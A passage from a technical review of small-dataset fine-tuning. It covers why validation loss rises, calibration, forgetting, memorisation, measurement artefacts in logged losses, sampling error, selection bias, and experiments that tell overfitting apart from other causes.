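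In the same study, a run on real data gave the opposite result. Chandok and Park fine-tuned the model to trace neurons in microscope images of the worm *C. elegans*. Its loss on held-out neurons rose from 1.31 at step 27,000 to 1.56 at the end of the run, around step 66,000. The share of markers the model placed within five pixels of the target peaked at 92.4% at step 62,000, long after the loss had begun to rise, and ended at 90.4%. The test set contained only 13 neurons, so the decline at the end may be noise.

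A particle physics study, *Comparison of Image Processing Models in Quark–Gluon Jet Classification* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), gives clearer evidence that continued training can damage a model's rankings. The researchers fine-tuned networks pretrained on ordinary photographs to tell from an image whether a quark or a gluon had produced a jet, which is a spray of particles from a high-energy collision. They trained the final classification layer alone or together with the last two or four transformer blocks, for 80 epochs.

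They tracked the validation AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen quark jet a higher quark score than a randomly chosen gluon jet. The networks with more trainable blocks tended to reach their best AUC earlier, and it then declined. The decline was more visible with 20,000 images than with 200,000. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so growing confidence alone can't lower it, and the networks must have become worse at telling the two kinds of jet apart.

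Training more blocks was still worthwhile if the developer kept the best checkpoint. The table shows the Swin network's test results at its best validation AUC, using the smaller dataset.

| Blocks trained | Trainable parameters | AUC | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,074 | 0.852 | 75.4% | 0.515 |
| 2 | 14.2 million | 0.866 | 78.5% | 0.468 |
| 4 | 17.7 million | 0.871 | 79.1% | 0.453 |

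Kim, Cho and colleagues plot the later decline but do not give its size. They suggest that training becomes less stable when many weights change at once and the data are limited.

### Conflicting evidence on forgetting

Kopiczko and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about general abilities than O'Neill and colleagues did. They tested Olmo3-7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Fine-tuning lowered the score, but for the same number of weight updates, many epochs on 200 worked solutions lowered it less than a single epoch on a larger dataset.

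The results disagree partly because the two groups made different comparisons. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and tested whether repeated or fresh examples did more harm. In the eight-epoch study, more epochs also meant more updates. Longer training could therefore cause more forgetting even if repeated examples cause no more than fresh ones would over the same number of updates.

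The starting models also differed. Kopiczko and colleagues used base models, which had little instruction-following ability to lose. Fine-tuning may even have taught them some, because the training data included examples of instruction following. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned 8B models on a single narrow task. Those models scored about 0.78 on IFEval beforehand, which suggests that they had already had instruction training.

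On MMLU, the model only ranks the listed answers without writing anything, while on IFEval it has to write a complete answer that follows every instruction in the prompt. A change in the usual length or format of a model's answers can therefore sharply lower its IFEval score without affecting its MMLU score.

Answer length could make this worse. The support answers averaged about 170 tokens, whereas the worked solutions could run to thousands. A model that has learned to write short support replies may fall short when asked for 400 words, without having lost any knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues report the steepest IFEval drop on the support dataset, which had the shortest answers of the four. However, they point instead to support being one of the tasks with many instructions of its own.

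Neither group ran both tests on the same models. Scoring each checkpoint on both MMLU and IFEval would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Repeating this on starting models with and without earlier instruction training would test the effect of the starting model.

### Worse calibration

Calibration can get worse late in fine-tuning even as accuracy improves slightly. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) compares two language models early and late in fine-tuning.

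| Model | Accuracy, early | Accuracy, late | Expected calibration error, early | Expected calibration error, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 93.4% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 95.3% | 96.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

The Qwen model's higher accuracy may be the only reason its calibration seems to have suffered much less. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is right 96.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 3.3 percentage points on average. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that calculation, both models ended with an average confidence between 99.7% and 99.9%, close to the maximum.

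Calibration worsens more when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised calibration error by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the standard formatting that marks each speaker's turn, raised the error by another 2.7%. Companies usually train such assistants on far more than a few thousand examples and often use other methods too, so these figures do not show how a small fine-tuning run would affect calibration.

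*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that training examples that match what a model already knows tend to make it overconfident. Repeating a small dataset might also make it overconfident, because the model knows every example after several epochs. This is an inference, since the study looked at what models knew before fine-tuning.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, also found that calibration was significantly worse after instruction tuning, and recommend label smoothing as a remedy. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct token slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over the vocabulary. In the earlier two-class example, with a target of 95%, the training loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and widening the margin further raises the loss. Huang and colleagues found that smoothing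 was much less effective in some settings, and they link this to the sizes of a model's vocabulary and internal layers.

Fine-tuning for higher performance may eventually create a trade-off between performance and calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which studies models trained on human preferences, describes a range in which further training can restore calibration without making the model worse at its tasks. More fine-tuning for performance moves models out of this range, and developers then need an explicit penalty on calibration error to keep it low.

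An overconfident model may still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which is enough for a system that sends the least confident answers to a person. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests this for translation, question answering and mathematics. It combines six models, three datasets and twelve ways of measuring confidence, and scores each combination by how well confidence ranks answers by quality. A score of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is random.

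After fine-tuning with early stopping, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations (statistically significant in 43) and better in 104 (significant in 47). Fine-tuning therefore does not reliably damage this kind of ranking, but it can change it a lot. In ten-epoch runs, the score dropped by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. The best measure of confidence also changed with the number of epochs, so a developer who relies on one needs to test it on the final checkpoint.

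### Verbatim copies of training text

A model that memorises its training examples may reproduce them for users, which is a serious problem if they contain private or copyrighted text. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, tracked this in models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. After every epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and counted the example as memorised if the model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly.

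Memorisation increased sharply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity reached its minimum. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so both reach their minimum at the same point. A developer who stops training when validation loss is lowest may therefore already have a model that can reproduce some of its training data. A single epoch can be enough for some text, as Borkar and colleagues found with emails.

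Kirchenbauer and colleagues confirmed that such copying comes from the fine-tuning. They had their models complete the last 50 tokens of the documents about invented events. Before training, the models almost never reproduced an ending exactly, and this stayed true for validation documents throughout training. The models learned to do so only for the documents they had trained on, so the endings were not simply easy to guess.

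Slack and Al Moubayed looked for an earlier warning sign by measuring how many sequences of four to six tokens the model's continuation shared with the original text, in any order. This score was usually higher than normal in the epoch before a model memorised an example completely. Stopping when the average score on the training data passed 20 out of 100 reduced memorisation with little loss of performance. Adding a penalty based on these sequences to the training loss cut memorisation by up to 40%. Weight decay and dropout are weaker protection. Slack and Al Moubayed cite earlier work in which neither fully prevented language models from memorising text.

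## Is the divergence real or an artefact of measurement?

A large, sustained rise in validation loss is usually real, but the size of the gap between the two logged curves is often wrong. Training software normally calculates the two losses under different conditions, and most of the differences make the training loss look too high, which hides part of the gap. A small validation set also makes each validation loss uncertain. The resulting noisy curve will tend to rise slightly after its lowest point, even if the model has stopped changing.

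### Differences between the two logged losses

| Difference | Error in the logged losses | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout on for training loss only | Training loss too high | Too small |
| Training loss averaged over an epoch | Training loss too high while the model improves | Too small |
| Weight penalty in training loss only | Training loss too high | Too small |
| Weight penalty in both losses | Both too high by about the same amount | About right |
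| Label smoothing in training loss only | Training loss too high late in training | Too small |
| Padding or other easy tokens in training loss only | Training loss too low | Too large |
| Long examples weighted differently | Either direction | Either direction |

The online primer *Training Loss > Validation Loss?* notes that training loss, because it is averaged over the epoch, is measured on average half an epoch before validation loss, and it shifts the training curve left by that amount. This correction works when the loss falls smoothly, but not when a model memorises examples after one exposure, as in Howard and Whitaker's run. Recomputing their training loss between the first two epochs would have given roughly 0.5, while the logged value was still about 0.8.

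A weight penalty affects the logged loss only if the software adds it to that loss. AdamW applies weight decay directly to the weights, so the logged loss does not include it. In Keras, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 adds 0.001w² to the loss for each weight w. The largest network in RStudio's *Overfit and underfit* tutorial has about 800,000 penalised weights. If their typical size were 0.05, the penalty would add 2 nats, almost three times the loss from an even guess on the tutorial's two-class task.

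If the validation loss includes the weight penalty, it can rise as the weights grow even if the predictions stay equally good. Users can easily be wrong about which losses include the penalty. According to the Keras FAQ, quoted in *Timeline for Overfitting in neural network* (2017), the software turns weight penalties off at test time. But the forum post *Be careful when using loss function value to compare models* describes a Keras user who found the penalty in the test loss too, after abandoning several days' worth of runs because their losses looked too high. The RStudio tutorial avoids the problem by using cross-entropy without the penalty for early stopping.

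Label smoothing also sets a minimum training loss, however well the model fits the data. With two classes and a target of 95%, that minimum is 0.20 nats. Mixed objectives cause a similar problem. Samuel and Charpentier trained on a weighted sum of the losses from their two tasks, so subtracting that sum from a validation loss for next-token prediction alone would not give a generalisation gap.

The way software averages loss over tokens can produce a gap between training and validation loss where none exists. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats, and the software also counts 300 padding tokens with an average loss of 0.01. The average falls to 0.13. Answers of different lengths can also distort the comparison. If a 100-token answer has a loss of 1.0 nat per token and a 900-token answer has 0.2, the average over all tokens is 0.28, but the average of the two answers'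 losses is 0.60. Software that averages within each batch and then across batches gives 0.28 when both answers share a batch and 0.60 when each has its own. Different batch sizes for training and validation can therefore give different losses on identical data.

### Gaps hidden by dropout

Strong dropout can make validation loss look lower than training loss in a model that has overfitted. Take a two-class model that relies on two features, each contributing 2.5 to a margin of 5. With dropout off, its loss on an example it gets right is 0.007. With p = 0.5, dropout removes each feature half of the time and doubles it otherwise. A quarter of the time both features are gone and the loss is ln 2, so the average training loss is

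$$\tfrac14\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-5})+\tfrac14\ln(1+e^{-10})\approx 0.177.$$

Suppose the model gets every training example and 98% of the validation examples right, and every prediction, right or wrong, has a margin of 5. Its validation loss is then 0.107. The logged gap (validation minus training loss) is −0.07, but the gap is 0.10 when both losses are computed with dropout off.

In the fast.ai forum thread *Train_loss at training is much more than the actual train_loss*, Seemant reported an image classifier with a logged training loss of 0.137 and a validation loss of 0.178. When Seemant recomputed both in evaluation mode, validation loss was unchanged but training loss was only 0.0155, which made the gap about four times as large. Another forum member explained that the logged training loss was a moving average that included earlier, worse versions of the model, and that dropout raised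 it further. Nobody measured how much each contributed, and this was one user's run.

A developer who compares runs with and without dropout by the gap between logged training and validation loss will overestimate how much dropout helps. A logged training loss that stays well above zero also does not show that dropout prevented memorisation. But dropout and epoch averaging distort only the logged training loss, so neither can explain a rise in validation loss.

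### Recomputing both losses

The remedy is to ignore the logged training loss and compute both losses with the same code. Before training, the developer picks a fixed random subset of the training examples, about as large as the validation set, and keeps it in the training data. At each checkpoint, the developer switches the model to evaluation mode and computes plain cross-entropy on both sets, with the same masking of prompts and padding and the same length limit. Summing the loss over all answer tokens in each set and dividing once by the number of those tokens avoids the batch-size problem.

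Evaluating each checkpoint takes little computation, because the model makes predictions without updating its weights. Kopiczko and colleagues tracked training token accuracy in a similar way. The loss on each example is worth saving along with the average, because the individual losses can be used to estimate how much of a change between checkpoints could be due to chance.

### Sampling error in validation loss

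*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the examples in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set of possible examples. If the loss has a standard deviation of s across n independent examples, the standard error of the mean loss is s/√n. With 100 examples and a standard deviation of 1.0 nat, the standard error is 0.10 nats.

Comparing two checkpoints on the same examples is much more precise, because an example that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

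$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of losses. Without the last term, the standard error here would be 0.14. If the differences between the checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across examples, it is only 0.3/√100, or 0.03. A rise of 0.1 nats is then more than three standard errors instead of less than one. Getting the same precision from separate validation sets would take about 22 times as many examples.

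The standard deviation of the differences can be much larger when a few confident mistakes cause the rise. In the earlier example of a classifier with ten mistakes in 100, validation loss rose from 0.325 to 1.000 as the margin grew from 2.2 to 10. The loss fell by 0.1 nats on each correct answer and rose by 7.7 on each mistake, so the differences had a standard deviation of 2.3. The rise of 0.675 is 2.9 standard errors, which is still convincing, but the size of the rise depends on only ten examples, and another sample of 100 might easily contain seven mistakes or 13.

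A validation curve can be smooth even when its sampling error is large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains that a curve measured on the same questions at every checkpoint does not show the error that comes from the choice of questions. If the validation set is unusually hard, every point on the curve is too high. Validation loss is also deterministic for a given checkpoint, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the developer sees no scatter that would indicate the error.

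Task scores often have a second source of noise, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging can reduce this noise. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks, they differed by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task. Averaging each task's results over five neighbouring checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

The standard error of accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the share of correct answers and n is the number of examples. At 80% on 100 examples, it is four percentage points, so the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 72% to 88%. Such intervals are too narrow for small samples. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), they contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 examples. If a model gets 20 out of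 20 right, the usual interval has zero width, at 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions. The Wilson interval is 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

### Documents as independent units

These formulas require independent examples, and tokens from the same document are not independent. If a document is about an unfamiliar subject, many of its tokens will have high loss. Suppose 100 documents contain 500 tokens each, and the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats. Treating all 50,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.009 nats. If the documents' average losses have a standard deviation of 1.0 nats, the correct standard error is 0.10 nats, about 11 times as large.

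Related questions make a validation estimate less precise than the same number of independent questions would. Miller measured this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that allowing for shared passages made the standard error three times as large. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) used validation sets of 305 to 313 mathematics examples that came from only 228 to 244 original questions, because some were rewordings of the same problem.

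A simple way to handle this is to resample whole groups. The developer draws groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, recalculates the difference in loss between two checkpoints, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results give an approximate 95% interval for the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for paraphrases of the same question. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on Miller's correction for groups are also unreliable when data are scarce.

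### Selection bias

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss makes that loss look better than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured losses have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats. On average, the lowest of the ten is 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.046 nats, below the true value. If it falls early in the run, later losses will be about 0.05 nats higher on average, so validation loss will seem to rise although the model has not become worse.

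Correlation between checkpoints reduces this bias, because noise that shifts all their losses equally does not affect which one looks best. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example with a standard error of 0.10 per checkpoint and 0.03 for each difference, ρ is 0.955, so the bias for ten checkpoints is 0.033 nats. In the John O'Bryan run, validation loss rose by 0.45 nats and was higher at every later checkpoint, so selection is very unlikely to explain the rise. Selection alone could easily produce a rise of 0.03 or 0.05 nats on a small validation set.

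A developer can test whether a small rise in validation loss is real by splitting the validation set in two, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on one half, and measuring the later rise on the other. If the rise comes only from selecting that checkpoint, it should disappear, on average, on the second half. Chang and colleagues propose a similar split to measure how much selection inflates accuracy gains.

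Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that this kind of selection can also make a model worse. They tuned the settings of kernel classifiers, which are much smaller than today's neural networks, on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. Cross-validation error, measured by repeatedly holding out part of the data, kept falling as they tuned. Error on new data fell at first but rose after about 30 to 40 tuning steps, because the validation data had in effect become training data for the settings.

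The problem grew with the number of settings. When Cawley and Talbot replaced a single scale setting with one for each of the 13 features in a set of heart-disease records, the cross-validation measure improved from 42.6 to 37.0, but the test error rate rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. They also found that tuning on all the data before estimating the error made the error rate look lower on all 13 of their benchmark datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even with only two settings to tune.

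*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as ending a search with a setting that does worse on test data than one that had looked best earlier in the search. To measure how often this happens, the researchers reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs, leaving out those in which tuning had barely improved the test result at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final setting did worse on test data than the first one tried.

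In a more detailed analysis of small models for tabular data, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by 47%. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using one validation split, cut the odds by 38%. Tuning on cross-entropy led to overtuning slightly more often than tuning on accuracy, but when it happened, the relative harm was less than half as large. These searches tried up to 500 settings, so a developer who compares ten checkpoints has fewer chances to pick one that scored well by luck.

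Chang and colleagues tested checkpoint selection directly in 60 small-data fine-tuning runs on mathematics problems. The table compares results on separate test questions for the final checkpoints and for those chosen using the full validation sets of just over 300 examples. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Selection rule | Accuracy compared with the final checkpoint, in points | Gain from using the full validation set instead of 32 examples |
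|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 [−1.37, −0.09] | 0.05 [−0.05, 0.14] |
| Highest validation accuracy | 0.01 [−0.33, 0.35] | 0.32 [0.10, 0.56] |

Choosing the checkpoint by validation loss gave slightly worse models than keeping the last one, and using about ten times as many validation examples hardly helped. The extra examples should have helped more if sampling noise were the main problem. More likely, loss and accuracy were best at different points in training. Choosing by accuracy did benefit from more examples, but the experiment did not show it to be better than keeping the last checkpoint.

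### Test sets, repeated splits and seeds

A separate test set keeps selection bias out of the final result if the developer does not use it to make any choices. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish language model fine-tuned on a small labelled dataset. The model's training and validation losses diverged after the early epochs, so the researchers chose checkpoints by validation performance and did not use the test set for selection or tuning.

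With only a few hundred examples, a test set takes data that the developer also needs for training. Cross-validation lets every example serve for both training and validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides 500 examples into five groups and trains five models, each with a different group held out. If the per-example loss has a standard deviation of 1.0 nat, the standard error of the mean validation loss is about 0.045 nats, compared with 0.10 for a single group of 100. The 0.045 is approximate because the five models share much of their training data. The developer has to choose the number of epochs separately within each fold, without looking at the held-out group, because choosing it once from all the results brings the bias back.

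Training with several random seeds addresses a different uncertainty, since changing the order of the training examples can produce a different model. It doesn't replace a larger validation set, because an unusual choice of validation examples could skew every run in the same way. Chang and colleagues grouped runs with the same settings when they calculated their intervals, instead of counting each seed as independent evidence. To compare two methods, the developer can average each example's loss over the seeds, subtract one method's averages from the other's and calculate an interval from the differences. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides these paired intervals, with corrections for related questions and repeated answers.

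## Which tests tell overfitting from other failures?

Even when both losses are computed correctly, validation loss may rise for reasons other than overfitting. Validation data from a different source than the training data, too high a learning rate, wrong labels or a loss of general skill can all produce similar curves. The curves alone rarely show which cause is responsible, so the developer needs an experiment whose result would differ between overfitting and the suspected alternative.

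### A shift between training and validation data

Suppose a company trains a model on last year's customer messages and validates it on this month's. If the company's products have changed, the model may learn last year's product names and get worse at predicting this month's messages, while still getting better at predicting messages from last year that it wasn't trained on. Training loss falls and validation loss rises, as in overfitting.

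A developer can separate the two causes by holding out a third set, drawn at random from the training source, and tracking its loss. If that loss also falls and then rises, the model is overfitting its examples. If it keeps falling while validation loss rises, the model is learning patterns that hold in the training source but not in the validation source. A gap between the two held-out losses that exists before training and stays constant only means that one set is harder to predict.

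The John O'Bryan run used competition problems from earlier years for training and from later years for validation, so a change in the competition may have contributed to the rise in validation loss. Holding out some solutions from the earlier years would have shown how much that change contributed.

Distribution shift and overfitting can occur together. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify land use in satellite images. They tested it on images similar to the training set and on systematically different ones. Between epochs 2 and 50, the loss rose from 1.58 to 2.83 on the similar images and from 1.83 to 3.40 on the shifted ones. The loss therefore rose about 80% as much without a shift as with one.

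### Too high a learning rate

When the learning rate is too high, the optimiser overshoots, and the weights can jump to values that fit neither the training set nor the validation set well, so both losses spike. If training loss then recovers and validation loss does not, the end of the run can look like overfitting. A training loss averaged over a whole epoch may hide the spikes, so it is better to check the loss on each batch.

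O'Neill and colleagues found validation loss rising in one-epoch runs, where repeated examples can't be the cause. Of the 682 LoRA runs that beat the untuned model, 24 ended with a validation loss clearly above their own minimum. All 24 used the highest learning rate in the sweep, 0.003, while the best rate was about 0.001 at every model size. When the researchers held the rate at 0.003 instead of lowering it during the run, validation loss ended 1.7 to 5.0 nats above its minimum.

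To test whether the learning rate is too high, the developer can repeat the run with the rate cut to a third or a tenth. A lower rate also slows memorisation, so the developer should compare the two runs at the same training loss instead of the same step. For example, if the slower run has a much lower validation loss when both have reached a training loss of 0.1, the original rate was part of the problem.

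Steps that are too large at the start of training can keep a model from learning at all. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) studied a problem then common when fine-tuning the language model BERT on small datasets. Some random seeds produced good classifiers, while others did no better than always choosing the most common label. Earlier researchers had blamed the shortage of data and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a model learned in pretraining.

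In the failed runs on RTE, the small sentence-pair dataset, training loss stayed close to 0.69, the loss from giving two labels equal probability. The models had not fitted their training examples, so they could not have overfitted them. Mosbach and colleagues found that the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished, so those layers barely changed.

One contributor was a missing correction in the optimiser. Adam's running averages start at zero, and to compensate, it normally multiplies the learning rate at step t by

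$$\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}{1-0.9^t}.$$

The usual recipe for fine-tuning BERT left out Adam's bias-correction factor. At the tenth step this factor equals 0.15, so omitting it made the step more than six times as large. Mosbach and colleagues restored the factor and trained for 20 epochs instead of three, with the same peak learning rate. Average accuracy on RTE over 25 seeds rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. Dropout stayed at 0.1 and weight decay at 0.01, so the improvement did not come from regularisation.

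### Growth of confidence alone

To test for growing confidence, the developer computes the temperature-scaled validation loss at each checkpoint. If it stays flat while the ordinary validation loss rises, overconfidence explains the rise. If it rises too, a single temperature may not have been enough to correct the overconfidence, or the model may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The developer then has to use the task score to distinguish between these two causes.

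Mosbach and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples for 450 BERT models trained on RTE. Accuracy did not decline even when training loss was as low as 0.00001, and they concluded that overfitting was not a problem. That conclusion holds for accuracy, but they did not report these models' validation loss, which may have risen a great deal.

Berta and colleagues suggest the Brier score for developers who do not want to fit a temperature after every epoch. For each example, this score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where the right class counts as 1 and the others as 0. It can't exceed 2, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate the average. In the earlier example with ten mistakes in 100, cross-entropy triples as the margin grows from 2.2 to 10, but the Brier score rises only from 0.18 to 0.20.

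### Wrong labels

When training labels are wrong, the model learns false patterns, so fitting every example does more harm. Wrong labels in the validation set make correct answers count as mistakes. If all ten mistakes in the earlier example were annotators' errors, every answer would be correct, but validation loss would still triple as the model became more confident.

The direct test for label errors is to correct the labels and repeat the run. The developer should check the validation set first, because the loss can then be recomputed without retraining. Checking just the examples that the model gets wrong can only raise its score, so the same people should also check a random sample of the others, without seeing the model's answers.

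Ranjan and colleagues used CIFAR-10-N, which combines the CIFAR-10 photographs with several sets of labels from human annotators, to study the effect of wrong labels. They fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier eight times on each set, for 100 epochs per run, and kept the same kind of label errors in the validation and test data. The models overfitted more when more labels were wrong, and their loss worsened more than their error rate.

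They then averaged each run's weights over all epochs up to a chosen one, averaged the outputs of the eight resulting models, and applied temperature scaling. The table compares choosing the epoch by the error of the single models with choosing it by the error of the combined model. All figures are test errors.

| Estimated share of wrong labels | Single model, at its own best epoch | Combination, same epoch | Single model, at the combination's best epoch | Combination, same epoch |
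|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| 9% | 19.2% | 15.9% | 22.2% | 15.7% |
| 17% | 28.6% | 24.8% | 31.6% | 23.5% |
| 40% | 46.8% | 44.3% | 49.7% | 42.9% |

With 40% wrong labels, the single models did best at around epoch 10 and were 2.8 points worse at epoch 24, but their combination was 1.4 points better at epoch 24 than at the earlier epoch. Ranjan and colleagues call this post-hoc reversal, because a step applied after training reverses the ranking of the checkpoints. The 1.4-point gain is larger than it looks, because even a classifier that always named the true class would have an error of about 40% on these labels. With correct labels, the choice of epoch made almost no difference.

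They explain the reversal by arguing that the model keeps learning useful patterns from correctly labelled images while it memorises the wrong labels. Its predictions on mislabelled training images changed between consecutive epochs about twice as often as those on clean ones, so averaging over epochs removes much of what it memorised. In their experiment, weight averaging lowered the training error on clean images and raised it on mislabelled ones. A developer could use the same signal to decide which training labels to check first.

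The same thing happened when Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B for six epochs, without weight decay, on Guanaco, a set of 8,850 chat examples. Between the first and second epochs, the single models got worse at predicting held-out answers, while the combined models improved. The single models ranked the wrong token first 32.8% of the time. Weight averaging and temperature scaling reduced this to 30.8% at the best epoch for the single models, and to 29.7% at the best epoch after averaging. With the eight-model ensemble, the corresponding figures were 30.2% and 28.9%.

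Task scores improved much less. MMLU accuracy rose from 46.6% for single models to 47.0% with weight averaging at the better epoch, and individual runs varied widely. A conversation can continue in many acceptable ways, so a next-token loss always contains something like label noise. This may be why reversal occurred without any mislabelled data.

Berta and colleagues explain the role of temperature scaling in their later work on calibration and refinement. The standard labels in their image datasets contain few errors, so their modest gains fit the finding that reversal is strongest with noisy labels.

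These steps also work as diagnostic tests. If temperature scaling removes part of a rise in validation loss, that part came from overconfidence. If averaging checkpoints or runs removes more of the rise, that further part came from errors that differ between models. The rest comes from errors that all the models share, and only better data or a different method can reduce it.

### Forgetting of general skill

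Fine-tuning can also raise validation loss by making the model forget knowledge that the validation answers require but the training examples never use. To detect this, the developer can track the loss on a fixed sample of general text, such as web pages or encyclopedia articles. The sample can come from the pretraining data, because the test measures what the model has retained.

A rise in this loss shows that the model has forgotten something, but not that forgetting caused the rise in validation loss. Mosbach and colleagues found that their failed BERT models had become much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and that their successful models had forgotten too, but less. When they put the pretrained weights back into about the top ten of the 24 layers, most of the lost ability returned. Since the failed models had not learned the new task either, the researchers concluded that failed optimisation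 had caused the forgetting, rather than the other way round.

To test whether forgetting is the cause, the developer has to prevent it and see whether the validation curve changes. One way is to mix general text into the training data while keeping the number of steps on the task examples constant. If the loss on general text then stays level and validation loss still rises as before, forgetting was a side effect.

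### Long pretraining and fragile models

The starting model also affects how much damage fine-tuning does. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo model from different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model always improved with longer pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and it did worse on several tests of reasoning and general knowledge. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

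They had tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen rate does not easily explain the drop. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model did not show the drop with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. When they trained the smaller model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on that task, but it also lost more of its other abilities.

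To look for a mechanism, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the models predicted web text. The damage grew with the length of pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. At higher learning rates, the damage was greater and outweighed the benefit of extra pretraining after less pretraining. At the highest rates, longer pretraining eventually raised the loss on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task as well.

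A developer who switches to a base model with longer pretraining but keeps the old learning rate may get a higher validation loss from the same examples, and could easily blame the small dataset. Lowering the learning rate and fine-tuning an earlier or different base model on the same examples would show whether the starting model is responsible.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined why the learning rate matters so much in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on chat data at a range of learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the pretrained model.

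Their explanation is that the shift in the representations grows in proportion to the length of a step, while each increase in length adds less to the reduction in loss. Suppose a step of size α shifts the representations by α and lowers the loss by α − α²/2. One step of size 1 then lowers the loss by 0.5 and shifts the representations by 1. Steps of size 0.2 lower the loss by 0.18 each, so the same reduction takes about 2.8 steps and a total shift of only 0.56.

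Rofin and colleagues trace catastrophic overtraining to the learning-rate schedule used in pretraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which lets a model settle where the loss curves more steeply around its weights. A later change of the same size to those weights then does more harm. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, forgetting after fine-tuning increased suddenly when the rate began to fall.

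Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. It also does not fully settle whether the number of pretraining tokens matters in its own right. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their small models, and those with longer pretraining were still more fragile. Longer runs spend more steps at low rates, which might reconcile the two findings, but neither group tested this. Rofin and colleagues report only training loss for the fine-tuning data, so their results do not show whether a lower rate would improve validation loss.

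### Excessive regularisation

Unlike overfitting, too much regularisation usually prevents the model from fitting its training examples. Training loss stays high even when measured with dropout switched off, and validation loss stays close to it. Developers mistake this for overfitting mainly when they look only at the validation loss, and they may respond by adding more dropout. If reducing the regularisation lowers both losses, it was too strong.

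A failed optimisation run also leaves both losses high. The developer can distinguish this from strong regularisation by repeating the run with several random seeds, since strong regularisation should make every run do badly. In the BERT experiments, some runs failed and others succeeded with settings that were identical except for the seed.

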